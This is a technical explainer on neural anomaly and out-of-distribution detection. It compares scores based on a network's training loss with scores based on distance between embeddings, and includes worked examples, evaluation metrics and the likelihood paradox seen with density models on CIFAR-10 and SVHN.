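# Detecting anomalies by a model's training loss or by distance between learned embeddings

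## The task and the two scores

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment in a bank's records or a cracked part on a production line. It differs from ordinary classification because anomalies are rare and unlike one another, and a new one may resemble no known example. A detector therefore usually learns from normal data alone and flags inputs that differ greatly from it as suspicious.

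A neural network trained on ordinary data offers two ways to measure how much a new input departs from that data. One is how badly the network does its training task on the new input. The other is how far the new input lies from the training inputs in the network's internal representation. Some inputs look ordinary by one measure and very unusual by the other.

### Normal data, scores and thresholds

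Normal data are the inputs that a detector learns from and should accept; "normal" here does not refer to the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, they define the anomalies as all points x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small constant. Nobody knows p⁺ for photographs or English sentences, so a practical detector instead computes an anomaly score s(x), a single number for each input that should rise as the input gets stranger.

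Ruff and colleagues note that some authors reserve "anomaly" for an input from a different source (a dog among cats), "outlier" for a rare member of the normal source (a cat of an unusual breed) and "novelty" for a new kind of normal input. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as the related problem of spotting inputs from none of the classes that a classifier has learned. The methods are largely the same, so "anomaly" and "OOD input" can both mean an input from a source other than the normal data.

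*Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) formally states the usual set-up, in which the detector gets only N samples of normal data. Test inputs then come from a mixture of normal and anomalous sources, and the detector has to sort them by raising an alarm for any score above a threshold. With no anomalies available, the builder has to set the threshold from normal data. For example, given 1,000 held-out normal inputs and a tolerance for 5% false alarms, the builder puts the threshold between the 50th- and 51st-highest scores. This roughly fixes how often future normal inputs will raise an alarm. It doesn't show how many anomalies will score below the threshold, and collecting more normal data won't help with that.

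Even the assumption that the training data is all normal is somewhat idealised. Ruff and colleagues point out that training sets with every example confidently labelled normal are rare in practice. People usually have a collection they trust to be mostly normal.

### Two scores from one network

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. Papers on autoencoders tend to call this vector a "code" or "latent vector". An encoder becomes useful by learning a task. When there are no labels, researchers use a pretext task, whose answers come from the data themselves. *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (Mai, Davies and Griffin, 2023) lists several, including identifying a photograph's rotation, filling in a masked word, and matching two altered copies of the same input. An autoencoder has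 the simpler task of compressing the input into a short vector and then rebuilding the input from that vector.

Every such task has a training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on a given input. Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over the normal data is low.

A loss score is an anomaly score equal to the network's loss when it performs its training task on the test input. For an autoencoder that reconstructs x as x̂, this is usually the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The method assumes that a network trained only on normal data will perform poorly on other data.

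A distance score uses only the network's encoder, not its performance on the task. The detector stores the embeddings of the normal data, embeds the test input, and measures how far the new embedding lies from the stored ones. This can be the distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding (kNN distance), or the distance to their mean in units of their spread in each direction (Mahalanobis distance). This works if the encoder places anomalies away from the normal data.

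Training lowers the loss on normal inputs, but it includes no anomalies, so nothing in it raises the loss on anomalies or moves their embeddings away from those of normal inputs. Neither score is therefore guaranteed to separate anomalies from normal inputs.

*Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (Sohn, Li and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes end-to-end systems from two-stage ones. In an end-to-end system, the trained network produces the anomaly score itself, usually as its loss. In a two-stage system, the network only produces embeddings, which a separate, simple detector then scores.

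### Five points on a line

A small linear autoencoder shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose the normal data are the points (−2,−2), (−1,−1), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The autoencoder compresses each point (x, y) to one number, its code z = (x + y)/√2, and rebuilds the point as (z/√2, z/√2). All five normal points lie on the line y = x, so the autoencoder rebuilds them exactly. Their codes are −2.83, −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 2.83, spaced 1.41 apart.

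Now let two anomalies arrive, A = (6, 6) and B = (0.5, −0.5).

| Input | Code | Rebuilt as | Squared error | Distance to nearest (other) normal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal point (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Normal point (2, 2) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 0 | 1.41 |
| A = (6, 6) | 8.49 | (6, 6) | 0 | 5.66 |
| B = (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

Point A lies far beyond the data, but the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly, so its loss score is the same as that of the normal points. Only the distance score flags it, because its code is 5.66 from the nearest normal code. The autoencoder rebuilds point B as (0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5, so the loss score flags it. The distance score misses B because B has the same code as (0, 0), which makes the distance 0.

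A better threshold would not help. Input A already has the lowest possible loss. Input B has a lower distance score than a new, normal point such as (0.5, 0.5), whose code lies 0.71 from its nearest neighbour, so any distance threshold that flagged B would also flag that point.

The reason is geometric. Any point in the plane has a component along the diagonal and a component across it. The squared error is (x − y)²/2, which depends only on the component across. The code depends only on the component along. By Pythagoras, for any normal point n,

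‖x − n‖² = (difference of the codes)² + (squared error of x).

Together, the two scores account for the ordinary squared distance. A's squared distance from (2, 2) is 32, all of it in the code, while B's squared distance from (0, 0) is 0.5, all of it in the error.

These results do not depend on a convenient choice of data set. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has points of zero loss arbitrarily far from all its training data, and they use points on this same diagonal to extend the argument to a simple non-linear network. They also trace the problem to one code representing a whole hyperplane of inputs, and B illustrates a consequence of this. Every point (t, −t) has the code 0, including (100, −100), which has a squared error of 20,000 but a distance score of 0.

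Statisticians have long known both kinds of point. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat subspace that fits the data with the least squared error, and a linear autoencoder recovers the same subspace. The outlier map in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) plots each point's distance from the subspace against its distance from the bulk of the data within the subspace. A point like A is a "good leverage point" and a point like B is an "orthogonal outlier". Despite the word "good", the map counts A as an outlier too. Engineers who monitor factory processes keep two control charts for the same pair of quantities, T² for the position of the code and Q for the reconstruction error, as *Toward a Better Monitoring Statistic for Profile Monitoring via Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends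 reading the two charts together. *Interactive and Robust PCA Graphics with FSDA in MATLAB* (2026) draws a single cut-off curve around both distances. In its example, a data set of places in Italy, Milan is far out on both distances, while Bolzano and Syracuse stand out mainly by their distance from the subspace.

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) added the two scores in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, using autoencoders trained on one handwritten digit at a time. They divided each score by its standard deviation on held-out normal images before summing. The sum beat reconstruction error alone in most cases, but did clearly worse with the digit 5 as normal data and a code of two numbers. There is some reason to expect the sum to work for autoencoders in particular. An input with exactly the same code as a normal point gets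 the same reconstruction, so the autoencoder can reconstruct both well only if they are close together. An encoder trained on some other task, without a decoder, doesn't guarantee this.

A and B also illustrate the distinction between far and near anomalies, which recurs throughout the experiments. A is a far anomaly because it is plainly unlike the normal data. B is a near anomaly because it resembles the normal data and is wrong only in breaking the rule x = y. It lies just 0.71 from (0, 0), which is less than the distance between any two normal points. No formula fixes the boundary between near and far, and resemblance depends on what one compares. Ruff and colleagues observe that a dog with the right fur can be closer to a cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to each other. They therefore distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet or a typing error, from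 semantic ones, such as the wrong kind of animal.

### AUROC and FPR95

To compare scores across thousands of test inputs, researchers need a summary number, and computing it requires labelled anomalies, if only in the test set. The easy way to get them is to take a collection sorted into classes, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and treat one class as normal. Researchers train the detector on that class and use the other nine as anomalies, then repeat this for each class and average the results.

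The most common measure of detection performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 100% means perfect ranking, 50% is chance, and anything lower means anomalies tend to score below normal inputs. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it needs no threshold.

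FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which class is "positive". From here on, the positives are the normal inputs, so the threshold is the point where the detector accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies that it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. If the anomalies are the positives instead, the threshold is the point where the detector flags 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake.

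FPR95 can depend heavily on which class counts as positive. Suppose that 18 of 20 normal inputs score 1, the other two score 5, and every anomaly scores 3. The AUROC is 90% either way. With normal inputs as the positives, the detector has to accept scores up to 5 to accept 95% of them, so it also accepts every anomaly and FPR95 is 100%. With anomalies as the positives, a threshold of 2 flags all of them along with two of the 20 normal inputs, so FPR95 is 10%.

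This ambiguity appears in published results. Denouden and colleagues report that reconstruction error, for an autoencoder trained on the digit 2 with a code of 16 numbers, has an AUROC of 0.827 and a false positive rate of 1.000 at 95% true positives. They report another metric separately with each class as the positive one, but they do not say which class is positive for the false positive rate. The 1.000 could mean that essentially every anomaly is missed, or that essentially every normal digit raises an alarm.

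### Where the encoder comes from, and which score it gives

The five-point example used one network and two scores, but real studies also differ in where the network comes from. Reiss and colleagues describe three sources. The encoder can be trained on the normal data alone, but there are often too few for it to learn much. It can be pretrained on a large general collection and then used frozen (unchanged). Or it can be pretrained and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the normal data.

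The source of the encoder and the choice of score are separate decisions, and together they make a grid. Each cell holds one example.

| Encoder | Loss score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the normal data only | Reconstruction error of an autoencoder (Denouden and colleagues) | Mahalanobis distance between codes of the same autoencoder (Denouden and colleagues) |
| Pretrained and frozen | Reconstruction error of a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches of a picture (Reiss and colleagues tried it and found that it worked badly) | kNN distance between embeddings from DINO, an image network that learned without labels (Reiss and colleagues) |
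| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Loss of a language model trained further on normal text (a 2022 study that Mai and colleagues cite) | kNN distance between embeddings from DINO after further training on the normal images (Reiss and colleagues) |

Some networks are trained to place every normal embedding close to a fixed centre c. Their training loss, ‖f(x) − c‖², is already a distance, so the two scores are the same. An encoder that sends every input to c would minimise this loss but could not detect anomalies, so designers have to prevent that solution.

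Elsewhere the columns are distinct, but studies often change row and column together. Suppose kNN distance on frozen DINO embeddings beats the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder trained from scratch. The distance score may be better, but it is just as possible that DINO learned from far more images and would have won under any sensible score. A fair test of the scores has to stay within one row, ideally with the same weights. Sohn and colleagues ran such a test on a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated. They scored test images first by the network's confidence in its answers and then by a density estimate fitted to its embeddings of normal images. Reiss and colleagues did much the same with two networks for tabular data, comparing the score from each network's training task with kNN distance.

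## How to score an input by its training loss

Scoring an input by its loss assumes that a network trained only on normal data learns to do its task on normal inputs but not on others. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, apply this method to language models that they train further on normal text. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection*, point out that a network that improves at the training task won't necessarily get better at separating anomalies from normal inputs.

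The premise can hold even if the training data contains a few anomalies. *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) cites an effect called inlier priority, in which normal examples produce larger gradients during training than outliers do, so the updates mostly lower the loss on normal examples.

The methods differ mainly in the task that the network performs on the test input.

### Reconstruction and denoising

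An autoencoder's score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², as in the five-point example. An autoencoder with enough capacity can bring this error down by simply copying its input, whatever the input is. Two variants make copying useless. A denoising autoencoder g receives the input with random noise ε added and has to return the clean version, so the score is ‖x − g(x + ε)‖². A network that merely copied would return the noise as well. A masked autoencoder receives the input with some parts hidden, such as square patches of a photograph, and the score is the error on the set M of hidden parts:

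s(x) = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖².

The same idea works for tables. In *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data*, Thimonier and colleagues (2023) train a network to fill in hidden entries of normal rows, using the row's other entries and other rows of the table. The worse the network fills in a new row's hidden entries, the higher that row's anomaly score.

A diffusion model is a denoising network that trains on many noise levels at once. At level t the detector mixes the input with noise,

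xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where aₜ runs from near 1 (almost no noise) to near 0 (almost nothing else). The network predicts the noise, and the score is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over several levels and several draws of ε. The choice of levels decides what kind of anomaly the score can pick up. Light noise destroys only fine texture, so the loss there depends on local detail. Heavier noise leaves only the rough layout, and the loss depends on whether the network can guess the rest from it. Close to pure noise the loss is nearly the same for every input, so those levels add little.

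### Predicting a transformation

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) use classification instead of reconstruction. They transform each normal picture in 72 ways, using every combination of flipping or not, nine shifts and four rotations, and train a classifier to recognise which transformation was applied. At test time, the detector applies all 72 transformations to the new picture and runs the classifier on each result.

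Let yⱼ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer for transformation j. The training loss, averaged over the 72 transformations, is −(1/72) Σ log yⱼ. Golan and El-Yaniv's simpler score is the average of the yⱼ, which should be high for normal pictures. The two scores can rank pictures differently. For example, with four transformations, one picture might have correct-answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and another might have 0.6 for all four. The first picture is more normal by average probability (0.675 against 0.6) but much more anomalous by average loss (1.81 against 0.51), because the logarithm puts no limit on the penalty for a single confident mistake.

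Their main score takes the classifier's usual mistakes into account. For each transformation they fit a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one, to the classifier's answers on normal pictures. They then measure how likely the new picture's answers are:

n(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) log y(Tᵢ(x))ⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ are the fitted parameters and y(Tᵢ(x))ⱼ is the probability of answer j after transformation i. Golan and El-Yaniv call the simple score only slightly worse. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, reran the method without the Dirichlet step and found a larger difference. Average AUROC was 81.6% instead of 86.0% on CIFAR-10, and 79.8% instead of 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes.

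The transformations must also visibly change normal data. Golan and El-Yaniv tested this on handwritten digits, with 8 as the normal digit and 3 as the anomaly. With a horizontal flip as the only transformation, AUROC was 64.6%, because a flipped 8 still looks like an 8. Replacing the flip with a seven-pixel shift raised it to 91.9%. When 3 was the normal digit and 8 the anomaly, the flip alone gave 95.7%. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection*, Ali, Khan and Kyung (2020) object to predicting the rotation of round objects for the same reason. For video, they shuffle five frames and train a network to predict which of the 120 possible orders it received. The score is the cross-entropy of the network's prediction, which is log 120, or 4.79, if it guesses uniformly.

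Nobody can rotate a row of a table, so Bergman and Hoshen's method for general data, GOAD, multiplies each row by random matrices instead: T(x, m) = Wₘx. It usually has 256 of them. A network f turns each transformed row into a feature vector, and the centre cₘ is the mean feature vector of the normal rows after transformation m. The closer a transformed row lies to a centre, the more probable that transformation:

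P(m′ | T(x, m)) = exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − c_{m′}‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖f(T(x, m)) − cₖ‖²).

The anomaly score is −Σₘ log P(m | T(x, m)), where Bergman and Hoshen add a small constant to each exponential in P. Without the constant, a row far from every centre can count as more normal than a normal row. Suppose there are two transformations. A normal row at squared distances of 1 and 4 from the right and wrong centres gets a probability of 0.953 for the right transformation, while a row at squared distances of 100 and 110 gets 0.99995. With a constant of 0.001, these probabilities become 0.950 and 0.5, so the distant row gets the higher anomaly score.

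GOAD thus combines the two kinds of score. Its anomaly score is the cross-entropy of a classification task, but it computes the probabilities from distances, and its training mostly pulls features towards their own centre and away from the nearest other one. The distances may not be essential on tabular data, since *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) got broadly similar results from a version of GOAD that used an ordinary classifier instead.

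### Contrastive losses

Contrastive training makes two altered copies of each input and trains the network to pick out the matching copy from a crowd. The usual form is NT-Xent. If z and z⁺ are the embeddings of the two copies, and the negatives z⁻ are embeddings of other inputs, the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the negatives, and the temperature τ sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. For sentences, Mai and colleagues get the two copies by running the same sentence through the network twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time. They use the NT-Xent loss directly as the anomaly score.

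Shenkar and Wolf (2022), in *Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data with Internal Contrastive Learning*, apply the idea within a single row. Their method, ICL, removes a window of neighbouring columns from the row and trains a network to match the remaining columns to that window, using the row's other windows as negatives. In a table with six columns and windows of two, each row has five windows. For each one, the network embeds the other four columns and picks the missing pair from the five candidates. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of log 5, or 1.61, per window. If certain columns are related in normal rows, the network learns to achieve a much lower loss on those rows, and a row that breaks the pattern should get a high loss.

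Xu's *Source code for deepod.models.tabular.icl* is a working implementation, partly adapted from the supplement to Shenkar and Wolf's paper. It uses windows of two columns for tables with up to 40 columns and windows of ten for tables with 41 to 160, with a temperature of 0.01, and scores each row by its mean loss over all windows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning*, sum the losses instead, which gives the same ranking because every row has the same number of windows. They then raise an alarm based on how far this sum is from its average on normal data, so an unusually low loss also counts as suspicious. Their formula also leaves the matching pair out of the denominator, while Xu's code includes it, which makes Xu's loss an ordinary cross-entropy that is never negative.

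### Words and likelihoods

A masked language model such as BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words). An input's score is the average of −log P(hidden token | visible text) over the hidden tokens. Mai and colleagues hide 15% of the tokens at test time, the same share as in training.

A next-token model reads from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, so the mean loss is

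L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

for a text of T tokens. Perplexity is exp(L). Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). The mean is 1.21 nats and the perplexity is 3.36, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 3.36 equally likely tokens. The sentence as a whole has a probability of 1/128, and 3.36 is the fourth root of 128. Perplexity and mean loss always rank texts in the same order, so for detection it doesn't matter which of them the builder uses.

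For images and tables, the corresponding score is −log p(x), where p is a density model fitted to normal data. This score relies on the assumption, stated in *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023), that anomalous events are rare and unlikely. Some networks compute p(x) exactly, but variational autoencoders and diffusion models give only an upper bound on −log p(x), which is then used as the score. A density can be greater than 1, so the score can be negative, and it is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other inputs.

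Manolache and colleagues' DATE has a different task for text. During training it replaces some of the words with random ones, and a network has to say which tokens are original and which of a fixed set of replacement patterns produced the text. At test time the text goes in unaltered. The correct answer for every token is then "original", and the score is the average probability of that answer:

PL(x) = (1/T) Σₜ P(token t is original).

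A low value indicates an anomaly. Manolache and colleagues also tried scores that ignore the correct answer and measure only the network's confidence. On AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics, the average AUROC was 90.0% for PL, 72.4% for the highest probability and 73.1% for negative entropy. The confidence scores do worse because a network that assigns a 95% probability to a token being a replacement is exactly as confident as one that assigns 95% to it being original.

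### Choices at test time

If the training task has a random part, the score is random too. With 15% of the tokens hidden, a sentence of 20 tokens has three hidden, and if its one odd word is not among them, the loss may barely change. One draw hides that word with a probability of 15%, and at least one of ten independent draws hides it with a probability of 80%. Averaging over ten draws also cuts the random part of the score to about a third. Hiding each token in turn removes the randomness, but it sets an easier task than the one in training because the network can see all the other words. For GOAD, Bergman and Hoshen found that fewer than 16 transformations gave poor results on KDD-Rev, a set of computer network records with simulated attacks, and that accuracy was stable beyond 16. On their two small medical data sets, more transformations continued to reduce the differences between training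 runs.

With NT-Xent, an input's score depends on which negatives it is compared with. Take a sentence whose two copies have a similarity of 0.8, with a single negative and the temperature of 0.05 that Mai and colleagues use. If the negative's similarity is 0.2, the loss is 0.000006. If the negative is a near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.69. A builder can avoid this by comparing every test input with the same fixed set of normal examples. ICL doesn't have the problem, because its negatives come from the row itself. Ali and colleagues also make scores depend on the test set, by rescaling the losses so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This doesn't change the ranking, but a threshold chosen on one test set will not carry over to the next.

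Total loss mostly flags long texts, so the mean loss per token is the usual choice for text. For example, a text of ten tokens at 2 nats each has a higher total loss than one of five tokens at 3 nats each (20 versus 15), even though its mean is lower. The mean is also biased, because it varies more over a few tokens than over many, so short normal texts appear too often among the highest scores. Comparing each text with normal texts of similar length would address both biases. For pictures of a fixed size or rows with a fixed number of columns, dividing by the length doesn't change the ranking.

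The mean also dilutes a local fault. If a text has 99 tokens with a loss of 2 nats and one with a loss of 12, its mean is 2.1, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary text. The highest token loss would reveal the fault, as would the highest patch loss in a picture of a scratched part. But normal texts contain rare names and odd spellings, and a longer text is likely to have a higher maximum. DATE scores each token, and Manolache and colleagues show a business story in which only a few words look anomalous. The average correctly accepts the story, whereas the maximum would have depended on those few words alone. Averaging over the worst few per cent of tokens or patches is a reasonable compromise. A score closer to the maximum suits small defects, while the mean suits inputs that are wrong throughout.

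Every score depends on when training stops. Mai and colleagues stop when the loss on held-out normal text no longer improves, or after 30,000 steps at most. Golan and El-Yaniv decide in advance to make three passes over their data, which they enlarge 72-fold. Neither rule needs anomalies, but it is less clear that either stops training at the best point for detection. Bergman and Hoshen got their best results on the two small data sets after a single pass, but trained for 25 passes on the large ones. When Manolache and colleagues trained DATE only to spot replaced tokens, AUROC could peak early and then fall steeply, which nobody can see without labelled anomalies. Training it to recognise the replacement pattern as well stopped the decline.

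The network's architecture can matter just as much. Thimonier and colleagues ran GOAD on thyroid patients' records and measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. The score was 72.5 with the architecture meant for those records and 17.2 with the one meant for the KDD-Rev dataset.

### What each score costs

The compute needed to score an input is naturally measured in forward passes, each a single run of the input through the network. An autoencoder needs one, and so does next-token perplexity, because the model computes the probabilities of all the tokens at once.

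| Score | Forward passes per test input |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder error, next-token perplexity, DATE | 1 |
| Masked or denoising loss averaged over K draws | K |
| Diffusion loss, K draws at each of L noise levels | K × L |
| Hiding each of T tokens in turn | T |
| Golan and El-Yaniv's transformations | 72 |
| GOAD | 64 or 256 |
| ICL on D columns with windows of w | D − w + 1 windows and their remainders |

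DATE is in the first row because it scores the unaltered text token by token, which takes one pass, or about 0.005 seconds on a single graphics card. Scoring a text by the replacement patterns would take one pass per pattern, and Manolache and colleagues trained with 25 or 50 patterns.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. A graphics card can process many altered copies of an input together, and some of these networks are tiny. GOAD's has eight hidden units for the small medical tables, so 256 passes through it take far less computation than one through BERT. The slowest methods run an optimisation for each input. Golan and El-Yaniv describe one, ADGAN, which uses gradient descent to find the closest match to the test picture that a generator network can produce, then uses the remaining difference as the score. It took so long that they ran it only once per experiment,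 while they averaged their own method over five runs.

### Loss on the input and loss on the output

A language model that predicts the next token computes −log p(x) for its input x. A translator or summariser does something else. It trains on pairs of an input x and an output y, and its loss is

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

A model trained to predict y from an input x fits only the second term of log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x). It assigns no probability to x, so its loss cannot directly show whether x is common or strange.

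A translation model's training loss compares its predictions with a human translation, which a new sentence doesn't have. The detector can only compute the perplexity of the model's own output, which measures how confident the model is rather than how wrong it is. Suppose the model receives a meaningless string and outputs a stock phrase, giving each token a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. For an ordinary sentence with several good translations, it might give each token a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. The detector would then score the ordinary sentence as more anomalous than the meaningless string.

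Transformation prediction lies in between. The correct answer, m, is always available, but the loss is −log P(m | T(x, m)), which again conditions on the picture without measuring how probable it is. Bergman and Hoshen object that the classifier's probabilities are valid only for the kind of picture it trained on, which makes the score vary widely on anomalies. Golan and El-Yaniv have some evidence that the score still reflects what normal pictures look like. They trained a classifier on the digit 3 and altered other pictures step by step to make them score as more normal. After 200 steps, pictures of 0 resembled a 3, while pictures of 3 had hardly changed. Masked-word loss and ICL also condition on part of the input, but they score the hidden part given the rest, so every part can be scored in turn.

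A chat model can supply both kinds of loss. Its loss on a question measures how unusual the question is, and its loss on its reply measures how much probability the model assigns to that reply. Developers who fine-tune such models often count only the replies in the training loss. Fine-tuning then does not train the model to predict the questions, so a low loss on a question may come more from the model's original training than from the normal data.

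## Why an unusual input can have a low loss

When the loss is −log p(x), anomalies can have a lower loss than normal inputs even if the model p describes the normal data perfectly, because the loss depends partly on how unpredictable the inputs are. Very simple inputs can have a low loss even if they don't resemble the normal data.

### Entropy plus divergence

Let q be the distribution of any source of inputs, normal or anomalous. Adding and subtracting log q(x) splits the average loss of model p on inputs from q into two parts:

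E_q[−log p(x)] = E_q[−log q(x)] + E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The entropy H(q) is the average loss that a perfect model of q would have on inputs from q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p) is the extra average loss from using p instead, so only the divergence measures how badly p fits q. It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

If p is a perfect model of the normal data, the average loss on normal inputs is the entropy H(p). The average loss on anomalies drawn from q is H(q) + KL(q‖p), which is lower than H(p) whenever KL(q‖p) < H(p) − H(q). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used this identity in 2022 to explain why detection by likelihood can fail, as Kim and Yoon (2026) recount in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

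For example, suppose a sensor reads 0 half of the time and each of 50 other values 1% of the time. A perfect model of the sensor has an average loss of 2.65 nats. If the sensor breaks and sticks at 0, the average loss falls to 0.69 nats, which is the sum of the broken sensor's entropy (0) and its divergence from the model (log 2). More training would not help, because 0 is the most likely single reading. Only a long run of zeros is improbable, and a score computed on one reading at a time does not take runs into account.

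### A Gaussian in 100 dimensions

The same thing happens with continuous data. Suppose that a normal input is a vector of 100 independent numbers, each from a standard Gaussian, and that p is exactly this distribution. The loss is

−log p(x) = 50 log 2π + ‖x‖²/2.

The first term of the loss is the same for every input. For normal inputs, ‖x‖² averages 100, so the rest of the loss averages 50. Suppose the anomalies have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Their ‖x‖² then averages 25, and the rest of their loss averages 12.5. The standard deviation of the loss is only 7.1 for normal inputs and 1.8 for anomalies, so an anomaly almost always has a lower loss than a normal input, and the AUROC is practically 0%. In terms of the identity, the divergence adds 31.8 nats to the anomalies' average loss, but their entropy is 69.3 nats lower than that of normal inputs.

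A Gaussian's density is highest at the centre, but in 100 dimensions the region near the centre has very little volume, so few normal inputs fall there. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) cites a theorem that most of the mass of a D-dimensional standard Gaussian lies near the sphere of radius √D, which is 10 here. Fewer than one normal input in 100,000 lies within 7 of the centre, while nearly all the anomalies do.

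Distance between raw inputs fails too. The difference between two normal inputs has variance 2 in each coordinate, so they are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart. The difference between an anomaly and a normal input has variance of only 1.25 in each coordinate, so they are typically √125 ≈ 11.2 apart. The anomaly is therefore typically closer to the normal data than a new normal input is. Mahalanobis distance also fails, because it equals ‖x‖ here and therefore ranks inputs exactly as the loss does.

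If an encoder mapped each input x to its length ‖x‖, the normal embeddings would cluster around 10 and the anomalies around 5, so kNN distance would separate them almost perfectly. But the normal data doesn't show that length is the feature to keep.

### House numbers that score as more normal than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found this failure in real images. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10. A flow is an invertible network f that turns a picture into a vector of the same size, and training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian, with density p_z. The loss is exact:

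−log p(x) = −log p_z(f(x)) − log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The anomalies were pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The losses below are in bits per dimension, which is a picture's total loss in bits divided by its 3,072 colour values.

| Pictures | Average loss of Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
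| Pictures of one constant colour | 0.589 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN test pictures a loss about 3,300 bits per picture lower than CIFAR-10 test pictures. Averaging five Glow models did not remove the gap, and early stopping would not have helped, because the gap was there throughout training. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, gave the same result. Handwritten digits (MNIST) also had a lower loss than clothes under a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST. But a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 a lower loss than SVHN.

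In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured an AUROC of 5.5% for detecting SVHN images with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and 99.1% with the datasets swapped.

Nalisnick and colleagues also report that a Glow model trained on SVHN has a loss of 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test pictures. Entropy cannot exceed the average loss of any model, so SVHN's entropy is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension. By the identity, SVHN's divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is then at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per picture. SVHN pictures therefore fit the CIFAR-10 model very poorly, and their loss is low only because their low entropy outweighs the poor fit.

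### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to variance. Using a second-order approximation, they show that a source with the same mean as the normal data but a smaller variance should get a higher likelihood. SVHN's average pixels are close to CIFAR-10's, and its variance is smaller in all three colour channels. They conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the anomalies do in the 100-dimension example. Greying pictures, which reduces their variance, lowered their loss as predicted. The derivation covers only flows that change volume by the same factor everywhere, although ordinary Glow also gives SVHN the higher likelihood.

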